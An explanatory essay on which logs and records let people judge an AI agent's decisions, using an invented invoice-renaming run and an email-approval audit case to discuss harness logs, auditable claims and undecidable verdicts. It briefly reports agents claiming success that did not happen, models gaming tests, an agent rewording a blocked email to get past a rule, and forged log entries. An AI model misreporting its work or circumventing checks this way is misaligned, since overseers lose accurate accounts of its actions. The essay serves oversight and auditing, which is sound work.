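# What records are enough to judge an AI agent's decisions

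## What an agent's run leaves on record

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly requesting actions and reading their results. The actions can be anything software can do, such as opening a file, changing a database entry or sending an email. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that already edit code, deal with customers and draft legal documents.

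People who judge an agent's decisions afterward usually didn't watch it work, so they have to rely on records. What those records contain depends on what somebody set up before the agent started. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events, but as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, it does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

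A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the stop. The environment is everything the agent can act on, including files, programs, databases, websites and other people's inboxes. A language model only produces text, so separate software, called the harness, passes messages between the model and the tools and carries out the model's requests. The harness usually writes the log as well. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) counts a program as a harness only if it runs the loop, gives the model tools, manages what the model reads and has at least one control that does not rely on the model following instructions. Engineers also use the word for an evaluation harness, which is software that hands out test tasks and grades the results after the agent harness has finished.

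### Twelve invoices

In this invented example, a small firm keeps 12 scanned invoices in a folder on a Linux computer, with names like scan_04.pdf. An agent must rename each file by date, supplier and invoice number, then email the list of new names to the firm's accountant.

The agent reads all 12 files. Two of them, from the same supplier and with the same date, carry the number 1047, though the amounts differ. The agent writes a short Python script that renames the files one at a time. The first of the two becomes 2026-03-02_Brandt_1047.pdf. The second is then given the same name and overwrites the first. The script prints "12 renamed", but only 11 files remain. The agent emails the accountant a list of 12 names, one of which appears twice, and reports success.

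This can happen on a computer that is working correctly. On Linux, renaming a file to a name already in use replaces the existing file, according to the manual's *rename(2)* page. According to the Python documentation, which Andrew Svetlov quotes in the Python tracker's *Docs* thread on renaming, Unix-type systems replace the file silently if the user has permission, while the same call on Windows raises an error. The identical script would therefore probably have stopped with a visible error on a Windows machine. The line "12 renamed" is not exactly false, because the script did carry out 12 renamings, but the reader takes it as a count of files.

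### One pass round the loop

Before each choice, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives for that choice. It consists of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and what has happened so far. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the loop, or makes a tool call, which is a request for one action together with its arguments, such as the command to run or the address to write to.

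*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces these steps in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own computer. In its example, the model requests the shell tool, specifying a folder and a command to run there that prints the file README.md. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the conversation under the same identifier as the request. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which chooses the next step.

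In the invoice run, the decisive pass starts with a tool call containing the renaming script. The harness runs the script and returns the text "12 renamed", which is the model's only information about the script's effect. The model can see the folder only through tool results, and it does not request a new listing, which would have shown 11 names. On the next pass it calls the email tool. It then writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. Bolin's sample closing message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and such a message ends the loop whether or not the file exists.

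### From the final answer to the machine

The final answer is the least informative record of a run, and it is poor evidence of success because the model itself writes it. De Macedo describes the familiar failure in which an agent meets an obstacle and reports a success that did not happen. In a post on harness design for long-running applications, the AI company Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human observer finds it plainly mediocre. The invoice agent can go wrong even without this tendency, just by repeating what its script printed.

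The final state is the condition of the environment when the run has stopped. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The final state is not itself a written record, so a person or a checking program has to inspect it, preferably before anyone else changes the folder. What they find depends on what they check. The invoice run would pass a check that every file name has the right form, since all 11 names do. Counting the files would reveal the loss only to someone who knows that the folder held 12 at the start. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, and warn that ordinary activity logs may lack some of this.

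Judging a run by its final state also hides how much failures differ. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project's code. Both get the same score for task success.

The action-result log is the ordered record of every tool call, with its arguments, and every result returned to the model. The harness is well placed to write this log because every request and result passes through it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging each step among a harness's basic duties. For the invoice run, the log holds the text of all 12 invoices, the script, the printed line and the email. A careful reader will notice two invoices numbered 1047 and a script that never checks whether a name is taken. If they also know how Linux handles renaming, they can infer that a file was lost, though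 no entry records the loss.

Arguments make this possible, and some logs leave them out. Zhao examined a draft internet standard for agent authorization, current in September 2026. Its minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. For the decisive steps here, a log with only those fields would contain little more than "ran a command" and "sent an email", and it would omit the script.

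A fuller record keeps the complete model input and output at every step, including any reasoning text the model writes before it acts. The complete input shows what the model had in its context when it made each decision. An action-result log can't always show this, because the results of tool calls go into the context but don't always stay there. When a conversation in Codex grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a process engineers call compaction. Twelve short invoices would be unlikely to trigger compaction, but twelve hundred might. The log would then list every invoice the agent had read, even though the two clashing numbers might no longer have been in the model's context when it wrote the script.

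Harnesses can save what they send to the model. TRACE, the auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), stores the complete context before each model call, the request sent to the model's provider, every tool definition and call, and every change to workspace files. It hides the logging software from the agent. It also stores the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because the same name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

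Even so, a harness can't record what happens on the model provider's server. In Bolin's account, OpenAI's server turns the request into the final prompt, sets the order of its first items and controls the content of the system message. The server returns the model's reasoning to the harness as a summary and an encrypted block that only the server can decrypt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks agent developers to log reasoning traces that include rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. A developer who builds on someone else's model may not receive all of that.

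The operating system or separate monitoring software can record a run at a lower level than the tool calls, if whoever runs the machine has turned recording on. These records can include processes started, files changed, network traffic, disk snapshots and screen video. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions file operations and network requests among the events that agent logs may also hold. In the invoice case, a record of file operations would show the overwriting as two files renamed to the same name, and a disk snapshot from before the run would contain the lost scan.

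| Layer of record | Usual writer | What it reveals about the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The model | A claim that the job is done |
| Final state | Nobody; someone has to inspect it | 11 well-named files |
| Action-result log | The harness | Two invoices numbered 1047, a script with no check for names in use, "12 renamed", an email with one name listed twice |
| Full model input and output | The harness, and in part the provider | Whether both invoices were still in the context when the model wrote the script, and any reasoning text about them |
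| Machine recording | The operating system or monitoring software | The renaming that replaced a file; the lost scan too, if a snapshot exists |

The layers run from thin to full, but a fuller one does not always contain the thinner ones. For example, the action-result log includes a listing of the final folder only if the agent asked for one. The terms for these records are also used loosely. Dubois and colleagues call any record from an AI system's use a "log", and Anthropic uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably, so an operator who promises "full logs" could mean almost any row of the table.

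Under Zhao's rule, how far to trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The model wrote the script that printed "12 renamed", so that line is not independent confirmation of the model's final answer, even though the harness logged it as a returned result.

### Four questions in one

"Was that a good decision?" sounds like one question about the invoice run. It is at least four, and they need different evidence.

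The arguments of the tool calls directly record what the agent asked for. It asked for a script that renames every scan without checking for clashes, and then for an email with 12 names.

The actual change in the environment was that the folder lost a scan. The agent's request does not establish this by itself, and the returned text suggests otherwise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a tool's response, which is an observation, from a model's statement about what the response means, which is an interpretation. Here the observation is that the script printed "12 renamed", and it would be a wrong interpretation to say that 12 invoices are now safely stored under new names.

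Whether the choice was sound, given what the agent had been told, is a separate question from whether it ended well. Suppose another program had put a file called 2026-03-02_Brandt_1047.pdf in the folder just before the script ran, and only one of the agent's invoices had that number. The loss would look much the same, but the agent would have had far less warning. In the original example, the agent had read both invoices, so the script was a careless choice unless their text had dropped out of the context. The later decision to report success is harder to judge. The latest result supported it, and a judge who looked only at that step might accept it, but the earlier readings and a list with the same name on it twice count against it. A judge needs the inputs as they stood at the time to assess such decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a log entry that reads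 only "selected tool A", which omits the alternatives, the constraints and the evidence then available.

The last question is why the agent chose as it did. Ezell and colleagues divide an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and note that the scheme doesn't imply a human-like mental state. Any of the four could explain the error with the invoices. The model may have missed the repeated number. It may have picked up the number without connecting it to file names, or made that connection but treated the second invoice as a copy it could discard. Or it may have planned a check for clashes and left it out of the code. Each of these failures could produce exactly the same tool calls and results.

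Reasoning text can narrow down the possible explanations for an agent's action. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that wrote about gaming their tests before they did it, but warn that such text does not always faithfully reflect the process that produced the action. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't help much either, because its answer is a new piece of text about the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes asking for a rationale after the fact from replay, in which someone gives the agent the same recorded inputs again and sees what it chooses.

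## Stating the question before choosing the records

Whether a log is enough depends on the question a reviewer wants to answer with it. Suppose the harness in the invoice run had recorded only the name of each action and whether it returned an error. A reviewer could tell from that log that the agent sent an email, but not whether the email went to the accountant or whether the folder still holds every invoice.

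Vague claims hide this problem. "The agent handled the invoices correctly" could mean that the agent carried out 12 renamings, that 12 files survive, or that the accountant received an accurate list. Only the first is true of the invoice run, and a firm that words its claim after reading the log can choose that meaning. US judges address the same problem by reviewing a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time and distrusting reasons it supplies later, as Brandes (2026) recounts in *Record Sufficiency*.

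### Four things to write down

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the actions must meet, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the judge must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which states what the records must show for each verdict.

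Most of the test for whether a claim about an agent can be judged comes from ordinary auditing. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, an accountant asked to vouch for a statement first checks that there are suitable criteria for judging it and that the evidence can be obtained. "Our agent is safe" fails this test whatever the logs show, because it gives no criteria for "safe". Who wrote the records matters more for agents than in ordinary audits, because an agent's own log is often the only record of what it did.

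In Zhao's worked example, a firm's agent summarizes the documents in a folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its authorization server is a program that issues permissions, called grants. All outgoing mail passes through a mail gateway, which logs deliveries.

| Element | The firm's sentence | The claim a judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | None | P-7, version 3: before sending, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment |
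| Actions and period | "Every external email", with no dates | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | None | Agent log (the agent), grant log (the authorization server), delivery log (the mail gateway) |
| Decision rule | None | Supported if every delivery in a complete gateway log matches a grant; contradicted by one agent email with no grant in a complete grant log |

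The new claim is narrower than the old sentence. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient in a single step. This is a drawback, because readers tend to take a narrow result as a broader one. Brandes gives the example of a dataset item marked "accepted", which people then read as "true". A firm that reports the March claim as supported should therefore publish the rewritten claim next to the verdict.

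Filling in a form also doesn't guarantee that the claim is clearly defined. Brandes tested an automatic format check for decision records, and it accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty. Someone has to read the entries and decide whether they are specific enough to use.

### Two histories, one log

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one of those actions broke the policy. It is supported if the records show that they include every action in scope and that each one met the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the judge must name the missing record.

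Some violations consist of an absence, such as an email that nobody approved. For these, the record that should contain the approval must also be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, failing to find an approval there doesn't prove that none was given.

Zhao's same-records lemma shows why a third verdict is needed. Suppose two possible histories of March leave exactly the same records, but the claim holds in one and fails in the other. A rule that uses only those records has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the histories, so a sound rule, meaning one that never returns either of those verdicts wrongly, must answer "undecidable".

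The thin invoice log, for example, has the same entries in two possible histories. In one, the two Brandt invoices have different numbers and all 12 files survive. In the other, both are numbered 1047 and one file overwrites the other. No judge can tell from the thin log whether a file was lost. The full action-result log distinguishes the two histories because it contains the invoices' text and the script.

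Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, turns the same idea into a definition. Let W(E) be the set of all complete runs that agree with the evidence E, where a complete run includes events that no log recorded. A violation is "supported" if it occurs in every run in W(E), "ruled out" if it occurs in none, and "unknown" otherwise. (These verdicts are about the violation, so a violation that Han calls supported is one that contradicts a claim of compliance.)

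If someone deletes records and leaves the rest unchanged, the evidence constrains less, so W(E) can only stay the same or grow. A firm verdict that holds across the larger set also holds across the smaller set inside it. Losing records can therefore turn a firm verdict into "unknown" but never into the opposite verdict. Anyone can test a judge by removing records and checking whether a firm verdict reverses.

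### One exception against a month of emails

The March claim covers every email in scope, so it is much easier to contradict than to support. A record of one email that the agent sent, plus a complete grant log with no grant for it, is enough to contradict the claim, even if all records of the other emails are missing. In every history that fits those records, the agent sent that email without a grant, so the claim is false.

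Now suppose the agent's log lists 200 emails in March, each with a valid grant. Suppose also that the agent sent one more email, without a grant, and that the agent's side never logged it. The log would look the same, so by the lemma the claim is undecidable on that log alone. This would still be true with 20,000 conforming emails. A record helps if it would have been different had the extra email existed, such as the log of a gateway that all external mail has to pass through.

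A signature or a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, can protect existing entries against later edits, but it can't reveal the extra email, which never had an entry. Zhao proves a similar result for approvals. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve the specific recipient and attachment, and only the agent's own software recorded the approval. No sound rule can then return "supported", because the same records could exist even if nobody had approved anything.

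These conditions are necessary but do not guarantee support. A gateway log is of little use if the agent can also send mail through a website. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording systems of several agents, has the same limit because it reveals omissions only on the channels it covers. It places independent recording programs at five points, including tool calls and messages between agents. Each program numbers its entries in sequence, so an omitted entry leaves a visible gap.

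The asymmetry reverses for a claim that something happened at least once. One authenticated record supports the claim that the agent emailed the accountant, but contradicting that claim requires a complete log with no such email.

### What the proofs assume

Zhao's proofs about coverage and approval depend on assumptions about who can falsify which records. Zhao assumes that the audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it did not take. The gateway and the authorization server are second writers, meaning parties outside the harness that keep their own records of the same run. Zhao assumes that they accurately record whatever passes through them and that the audited party can't alter or forge their records. Zhao also assumes that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

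Each assumption can fail, with different results:

- If the audited party can invent entries, an entry in the agent's log no longer proves that the agent acted. This is a realistic worry, since an experiment that Zhao cites planted fabricated entries in a harness's log and a hash chain did not flag them.
- If the gateway misses some emails, the judge loses the basis for "supported". A contradiction can survive, because it needs only one established email.
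- If the authorization server fails to log some grants, an email that a person properly approved will look like a violation.
- If a colleague uses someone else's signed-in account, the log attributes the approval to the wrong person.

The same-records lemma holds even when all of these assumptions fail, because it uses none of them. Dropping an assumption adds possible histories, so a judge who knows the assumption is doubtful will answer "undecidable" more often. A judge who doesn't know will sometimes return a firm but wrong verdict. Checking the record more carefully without outside evidence may not reveal the error. Brandes built false decision records that passed every automatic check, and argues that only something outside the record can establish whether it is true.

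### The March emails

Zhao invented the records in the email case for teaching, and no agent was involved. The case covers five states of the evidence, from a settings file to a signed log that conflicts with the gateway.

In State A, the judge has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent was able to do, but it contains no record of any email, so the judge can't decide the March claim.

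State B adds three records of an email labelled tx-19. The agent's log refers to a grant. The authorization server logged a person's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and the same attachment hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does). The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with a matching hash it had computed itself. This email met the policy, and each of the three records supporting that finding has a different writer. The March claim remains undecidable until someone matches every other delivery too.

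State C concerns tx-23, an email the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, under a user's account, but doesn't identify a grant. The gateway confirms the delivery. The authorization server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. These records therefore contradict the March claim.

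The firm might well argue that a person did approve tx-23, since the log contains a confirmation. Under the original wording, that argument would be reasonable. Policy P-7 rules it out by requiring a grant from the authorization server, which is why the policy has to be written down before anyone looks at tx-23. The verdict doesn't establish what the user understood or intended when the confirmation appeared, or who is legally responsible.

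For tx-31, in State D, the agent's log contains no reference to a grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao says reporting a violation here would be an error, and treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

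In State E, the agent's log is signed and passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The server has no grant for the fourth, so it looks like another tx-23. But a person could have used the same account, in which case the email is outside the claim. The case stays undecidable until another record, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent the email.

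The completed worksheet lists the March claim as contradicted by tx-23 and leaves tx-31 and the fourth email undecidable. Those results are consistent only if the lost hour in State D falls outside the period when someone could have approved tx-23. P-7 allows approval in advance, so a gap in the grant log shortly before 6 March could have hidden a valid grant and made tx-23 undecidable too.

Zhao states that nobody has tested the method. The proposed test would plant known violations in complete records and then delete fields, entries or the independent log. It would count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false contradictions, and time each check. The case shows that the definitions fit together, but until someone runs the test, it is unclear whether two auditors would apply them the same way or finish in reasonable time.

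### A field nobody logged

The firm had the grant log for tx-31 and lost it. A log can also lack information from the start because its designer left out a field. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study such omissions in *Auditable Agents* for rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval".

Each rule needs a certain set of fields, such as the tool's name, the approval and its time. If one of those fields is missing from every log entry that could bear on the rule, the rule is undecidable. The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires the relevant entries, taken together, to supply every field in the set, and they don't. Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep. In practice, it means that logging more events doesn't help if the new entries lack the same field. If no entry records the recipient, a rule about recipients is undecidable whether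 the log has ten entries or a million, and so is every other rule that needs the recipient.

They therefore measure missing events and missing fields separately, using the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the average share of needed fields that survive for each recorded action. A log that lists every tool call but omits all arguments and results scores perfectly on the first measure and close to zero on the second. The draft authorization standard mentioned earlier would permit roughly this kind of log, because its minimum fields omit arguments.

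The result is a little too strict as stated. Suppose a rule says that both the recipient and the attachment must be on an approved list, and the log omits the attachment. An email to an unapproved recipient breaks the rule whatever was attached. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, handle this correctly by marking each elementary condition true, false or unknown. A rule that joins two conditions with "and" is false if either one is false. So when a field is missing, the log can never prove that an email complied, but it can sometimes prove that an email broke the rule.

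Later analysis can't restore a field that left no trace anywhere. Signing the log afterwards doesn't help much either, because a signature can only show whether the log changed after it was signed. So the people who choose the fields need to know the rules before the run.

### Does this leave most claims undecidable?

This standard would be of little use if it usually returned "undecidable", and some evidence suggests that it would. Han applied a similar standard to 156 published traces from multi-agent systems. None established any of the four kinds of violation under study. 147 left everything unresolved, and the other 9 only ruled out one narrow failure. Results from privacy law are less discouraging. Garg and colleagues examined the 84 clauses of HIPAA, the US health privacy rule, that govern sending information. They estimated that a program with suitable logs could settle every elementary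 condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24.

The first of these results reflects the traces more than the standard. Han also applied the same definitions to three independently developed systems whose own code recorded the necessary evidence. The checks identified the violation in all 37 runs in which Han had deliberately broken a rule, and in none of the matched runs with the rule intact. This shows that the verdicts become firm once the right records exist. It is not evidence of skill at diagnosis, because Han wrote the checks to read exactly those records.

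Zhao responds to the worry by arguing that an undecidable verdict shows which record would have settled the question. For tx-31, the firm should log the linking identifier on every email. For the fourth email, the gateway should record which program connected to it.

Garg and colleagues had already turned this reply into a procedure. Their algorithm takes a policy and an incomplete log, settles what it can from the log, and returns a "residual policy" containing only the conditions still open. In their example, the policy requires a hospital's records office to answer a patient's request for her information as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. The first pass over the log leaves the duty to reply open. A later entry records that Bob from the records office sent her a message on day 11. A second pass leaves three questions: whether the message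 contained her medical record, whether it was infeasible to reply on day 3, and whether it was infeasible to reply on day 7. A person must still answer these questions, but doesn't have to read the whole log to do so.

The judge can sometimes fetch the missing evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends that an AI judge query the state of the environment when the supplied text does not show whether the task succeeded. This works only while the evidence still exists.

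Forcing a firm verdict doesn't remove the uncertainty. Han gave a language model 768 sets of records with the decisive evidence deleted. With a general prompt, the model claimed certainty in 576 of them. Prompts that spelled out what counts as sufficient evidence cut the rate to 53 of 533 usable answers in one version and 8 of 435 in another. But many answers in both versions were unusable, and the comparison was inconclusive by the criteria Han had registered in advance.

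An operator can gain from an undecidable verdict, because if it keeps few logs, the records will rarely contradict its claims. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a claim. It is probably fairest for the operator to bear it, since the operator makes the claim and usually decides what to log. If a buyer asks for proof that a person approves every external email, a verdict of "undecidable" doesn't provide it.

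## What requested actions and returned results can establish

It is often easier to establish what an agent chose than how that choice affected the machine. Other people and programs can change the invoice folder without leaving any trace in the log, but the model that wrote the renaming script had only the input the harness sent it. A log that preserves that input and the script therefore contains everything about the situation that could have affected the choice. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and real harnesses often don't meet its assumptions.

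### From context to choice

Let h_t be the context at step t, and a_t the action the model then chooses, such as a tool call or a closing message. The model gives each possible action a probability, π(a_t | h_t), and a_t is one draw from those probabilities, so the same context can lead to different actions. Researchers call π the model's policy, which is a different sense of the word from rules for the agent such as P-7.

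Let s_t stand for the state of the machine at that moment, including its files, running programs and database entries. The model can't inspect s_t. Parts of it enter the context when a tool returns them, and anything else on the machine can affect the choice only by first changing the context. So for a judge who already knows h_t, learning s_t as well doesn't change the probability of any choice:

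P(a_t | h_t, s_t) = P(a_t | h_t)

The machine's state can affect the agent's choices only through the agent's context. An agent that finds 12 invoices in a folder will act differently from one that finds none, because the two have different results in their contexts.

Suppose two machines give an agent identical contexts, but only one of them keeps a backup of every file. The agent is equally likely to write the careless script on both, so a judge who condemns the script on one machine and excuses it on the other is judging luck. If the log keeps h_t and a_t word for word, they are enough to assess what the agent chose and on what information. The agent can still be at fault for some gaps in its knowledge. It could have asked for a listing of the folder, and it also made the decision not to ask in a known context.

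The same log does not determine what happens next on the machine. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with incomplete information, describes the environment with two further probabilities, T(next state | s_t, a_t) and Z(result | next state, a_t). The log contains the action and the result, but neither state. A result narrows down the possible states only as far as the tool reports them. For example, "12 renamed" is consistent with a folder that now holds either 12 files or 11.

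Several papers assume the first half of this argument in their definitions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines the policy as a function of the history because the agent can't directly observe the underlying state. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), the agent draws its next action from the user's task and the sequence of past actions and results, which is almost exactly what an action-result log contains. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) adds the tool descriptions and says that the agent receives no information beyond these and the returned observations. These definitions don't establish that a particular harness conforms to them.

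*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) raises the main objection, that "LLM agents do not act on raw interaction history." Its formula is a_t = M(E(H_t)), where H_t is the raw history, M is the model and E is the software that selects, shortens and rewrites the history before the model reads it. The equation above still holds if h_t means E(H_t), the text that reached the model. But the action-result log can't be treated as that text, which is a common shortcut. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) calls the full history "sufficient by construction" because nobody has intentionally discarded anything from it, but that guarantee no longer holds once the harness discards something.

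### When the log is not the context

Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that maintains a code repository under the rule that it must not delete release files unless a certain check succeeds. Comments, test logs and planning notes pile up until the history no longer fits in the context window. The harness may drop the rule, replace it with a weaker summary, or keep its wording but attach it to the wrong object. If the agent then deletes the files, the log contains the rule and the deletion, and a reader will probably conclude that the agent ignored an instruction that was still in its context.

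His tests show that this can happen, but not how often. Across five simulated set-ups, every method of assembling the context kept the rule when the history fit within the limit. When the history was moderately too long, cutting off old text or keeping a running summary lost the rule in 7 of 10 cases, and when it was much too long, in all 10. He also replayed published agent runs, which had not exceeded their original limits, under artificially tight ones. Rules in a protected part of the context survived, but rules stored in the ordinary task history could disappear or weaken. In a separate test of behavior, the model proposed no unsafe action in 90 trials, so a missing rule is not evidence that the agent broke it.

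Some agents also edit their own context. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), the model can archive or delete blocks of what it has read. Once the context is too full, the harness disables the ordinary tools until the model has made room. A log limited to ordinary tool calls would not show what the model deleted or when its tools were disabled. If the invoice agent had deleted the text of one Brandt invoice before writing its script, that deletion might be the decision to criticize.

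Stored memory can change an agent's behavior while the rest of its input stays the same. In an experiment in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials with fixed search results. A stored note that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources presenting misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points, though the effect varied a lot between models. A judge who had only the questions, search results and answers couldn't explain either shift. The action-result log includes a memory that the agent fetches with a tool, but it may omit one that the harness inserts into the system prompt (the standing instructions) or a hidden message.

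The harness can load other material from the machine in the same way. Pi, the open-source harness used in that experiment, looks by default for project instruction files and installed extensions on the computer where it runs. These files can influence the model without the model requesting them through a tool call. The equation still holds because their text is part of h_t.

Tool descriptions are part of the context too. Research cited in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* found that longer or more positive descriptions can make a model choose a tool more often. In a public set of 1,000 runs, Santos-Grueiro counted 113 with altered tool descriptions, and the agent used an altered tool in 65 of those. A log that gives only the tool's name would look the same whether or not its description had been altered.

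A log should record images as carefully as text. If the invoice agent received the scans as pictures, a log with only the extracted text can't show whether "1047" was legible. A log with only file paths is worse here, because the agent later overwrote the file at one of those paths.

The argument applies to each model call separately, which matters when an agent hands work to a sub-agent with its own context. The main agent's log may hold only the assignment and the answer returned. Those records are enough to assess the main agent's decision to rely on the answer, but not the sub-agent's own decisions. Conversely, in an example from Nian and colleagues, the log records one agent's call to an outside service but not that another agent had delegated the task.

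π belongs to a particular model with particular settings, and a log of one run shows only one draw from it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) compares three runs on the same record, which contained a negative trade price. All three ended with the decision to quarantine it. In one run, the agent consulted earlier fixes twice and called the tool that escalates the case to a human. In the other two, it consulted earlier fixes three times and recorded no escalation. Each log supports claims about its own run, but not about what the agent usually does.

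Lowering the temperature, the randomness setting, doesn't fully solve this. *Belief-State Engine* notes that the outputs of commercial chat services can vary even at temperature zero. The equation still holds as long as this variation is unrelated to the state of the agent's machine.

### Fields the log needs

These gaps lead to a longer list of fields than most people would expect from a log of actions and results.

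| What to record | What a judge can't otherwise tell |
|---|---|
| The complete input to each model call, including instructions, memory and images | What information the agent had when it chose |
| The tool definitions offered in that call | Which actions were available, and how the harness described them |
| Every tool call with its full arguments, and the full result or error | What the agent asked for and what it learned |
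| Blocked and cancelled calls, and approvals | Whether an action was a first attempt or a retry after a refusal |
| Every shortening, archiving or deletion of context | When earlier information disappeared, and who removed it |
| The model requested and reported, sampling settings, and software versions | Which policy produced the choice |
| The identity of each agent and its parent run | Whose choice it was |
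| The order and time of each step | What the agent could have known by then |
| A marker for each missing field | Whether somebody withheld the evidence or nobody captured it |

Blocked calls are easy to overlook because they change nothing in the environment. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrote an email after a rule blocked the first version, then obtained a person's approval. Someone reading a log with only the delivered email can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them. *Agentao* (2026), a harness design, requires a permission entry for every attempted call. Denied and cancelled calls also need an entry for how they ended that can't be mistaken for an ordinary success.

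*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends marking missing fields in a log and recording the version of the log format. To check a log for gaps, the tool in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) groups log entries into decisions and labels each required property of a decision as fully fillable, partially fillable, structurally unfillable or opaque. Running such a check on a short trial run would show an operator what the real log will lack before they rely on it.

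Zhu and Pu (2026) show in *TelemetrySuffBench* how much the choice of fields matters. They generated 312 synthetic runs in which agents updated tickets, documents or orders. In 216 of them, one component picked a valid reference to the wrong record, and several steps later another component used it to update that record. They tested whether five language models could tell if a run had failed and identify the step where the fault began.

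With the full record, the models named the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. When Zhu and Pu cut the record to generic fields from two common logging standards, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, the models still detected failures almost perfectly but named the right step at most 0.5% of the time. When they removed only the decision content, which is the reference that a component had picked, no model named the right step in any case.

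That last result is partly due to the experiment's design. The faulty runs come in pairs that become identical when the decision content is removed, so no model could have been right about more than half of them. The exact percentages also depend on one artificial type of fault. Still, the contrast shows that a log can be excellent for noticing failures but nearly useless for finding the choice that caused them.

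### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues measure missing events with the action coverage rate and missing fields with record fidelity. A relevant action counts as covered if the log has at least one field about it. Record fidelity is the share of needed fields that the log has, averaged over the covered actions only.

Suppose the invoice run had 14 relevant actions (12 readings, one script and one email), and each needs three fields (the tool, the arguments and the result). A log that omits only the text of the script has a coverage of 14/14, or 1, and a fidelity of 41/42, or about 0.98. Fidelity stays high because the average gives each reading of an invoice the same weight as the script that destroyed one. But the script's text is the most important evidence in the run, and the missing-field result implies that the other 41 fields don't make up for its absence.

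If the log omits the script's entry, coverage falls to 13/14, or about 0.93, but fidelity rises to 1 because the badly recorded action no longer counts. An operator who reports only fidelity could improve the figure by deleting poor entries. Reporting both measures separately for actions that change something would be safer.

A log could score 1 on both measures and still lack other parts of the context, such as the system prompt, a stored memory or any record of when the harness dropped an invoice from the conversation. Calculating coverage also requires a count of the actions that took place, which the log can't supply.

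Recording calls in full need not slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues' tool checks each call before it runs and writes a protected record. Together, these steps added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Storing the complete context at every step takes more space, and the text may contain private data.

### What the invoice log supports

The invoice run is short, so we can assume that the log holds each complete context and that nothing dropped out. Both invoices numbered 1047 were therefore in the context when the agent wrote the script, so the script was a careless choice. The log also contains no new listing of the folder between the script and the email.

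If the log is incomplete, the agent may have rechecked the folder without the log showing it. The complete contexts help rule this out, because any listing a tool returned to the model would appear in the input to the next call, even if the harness had failed to log the tool call. No new listing appears there, so a judge can conclude that the agent had no fresh view of the folder when it reported success.

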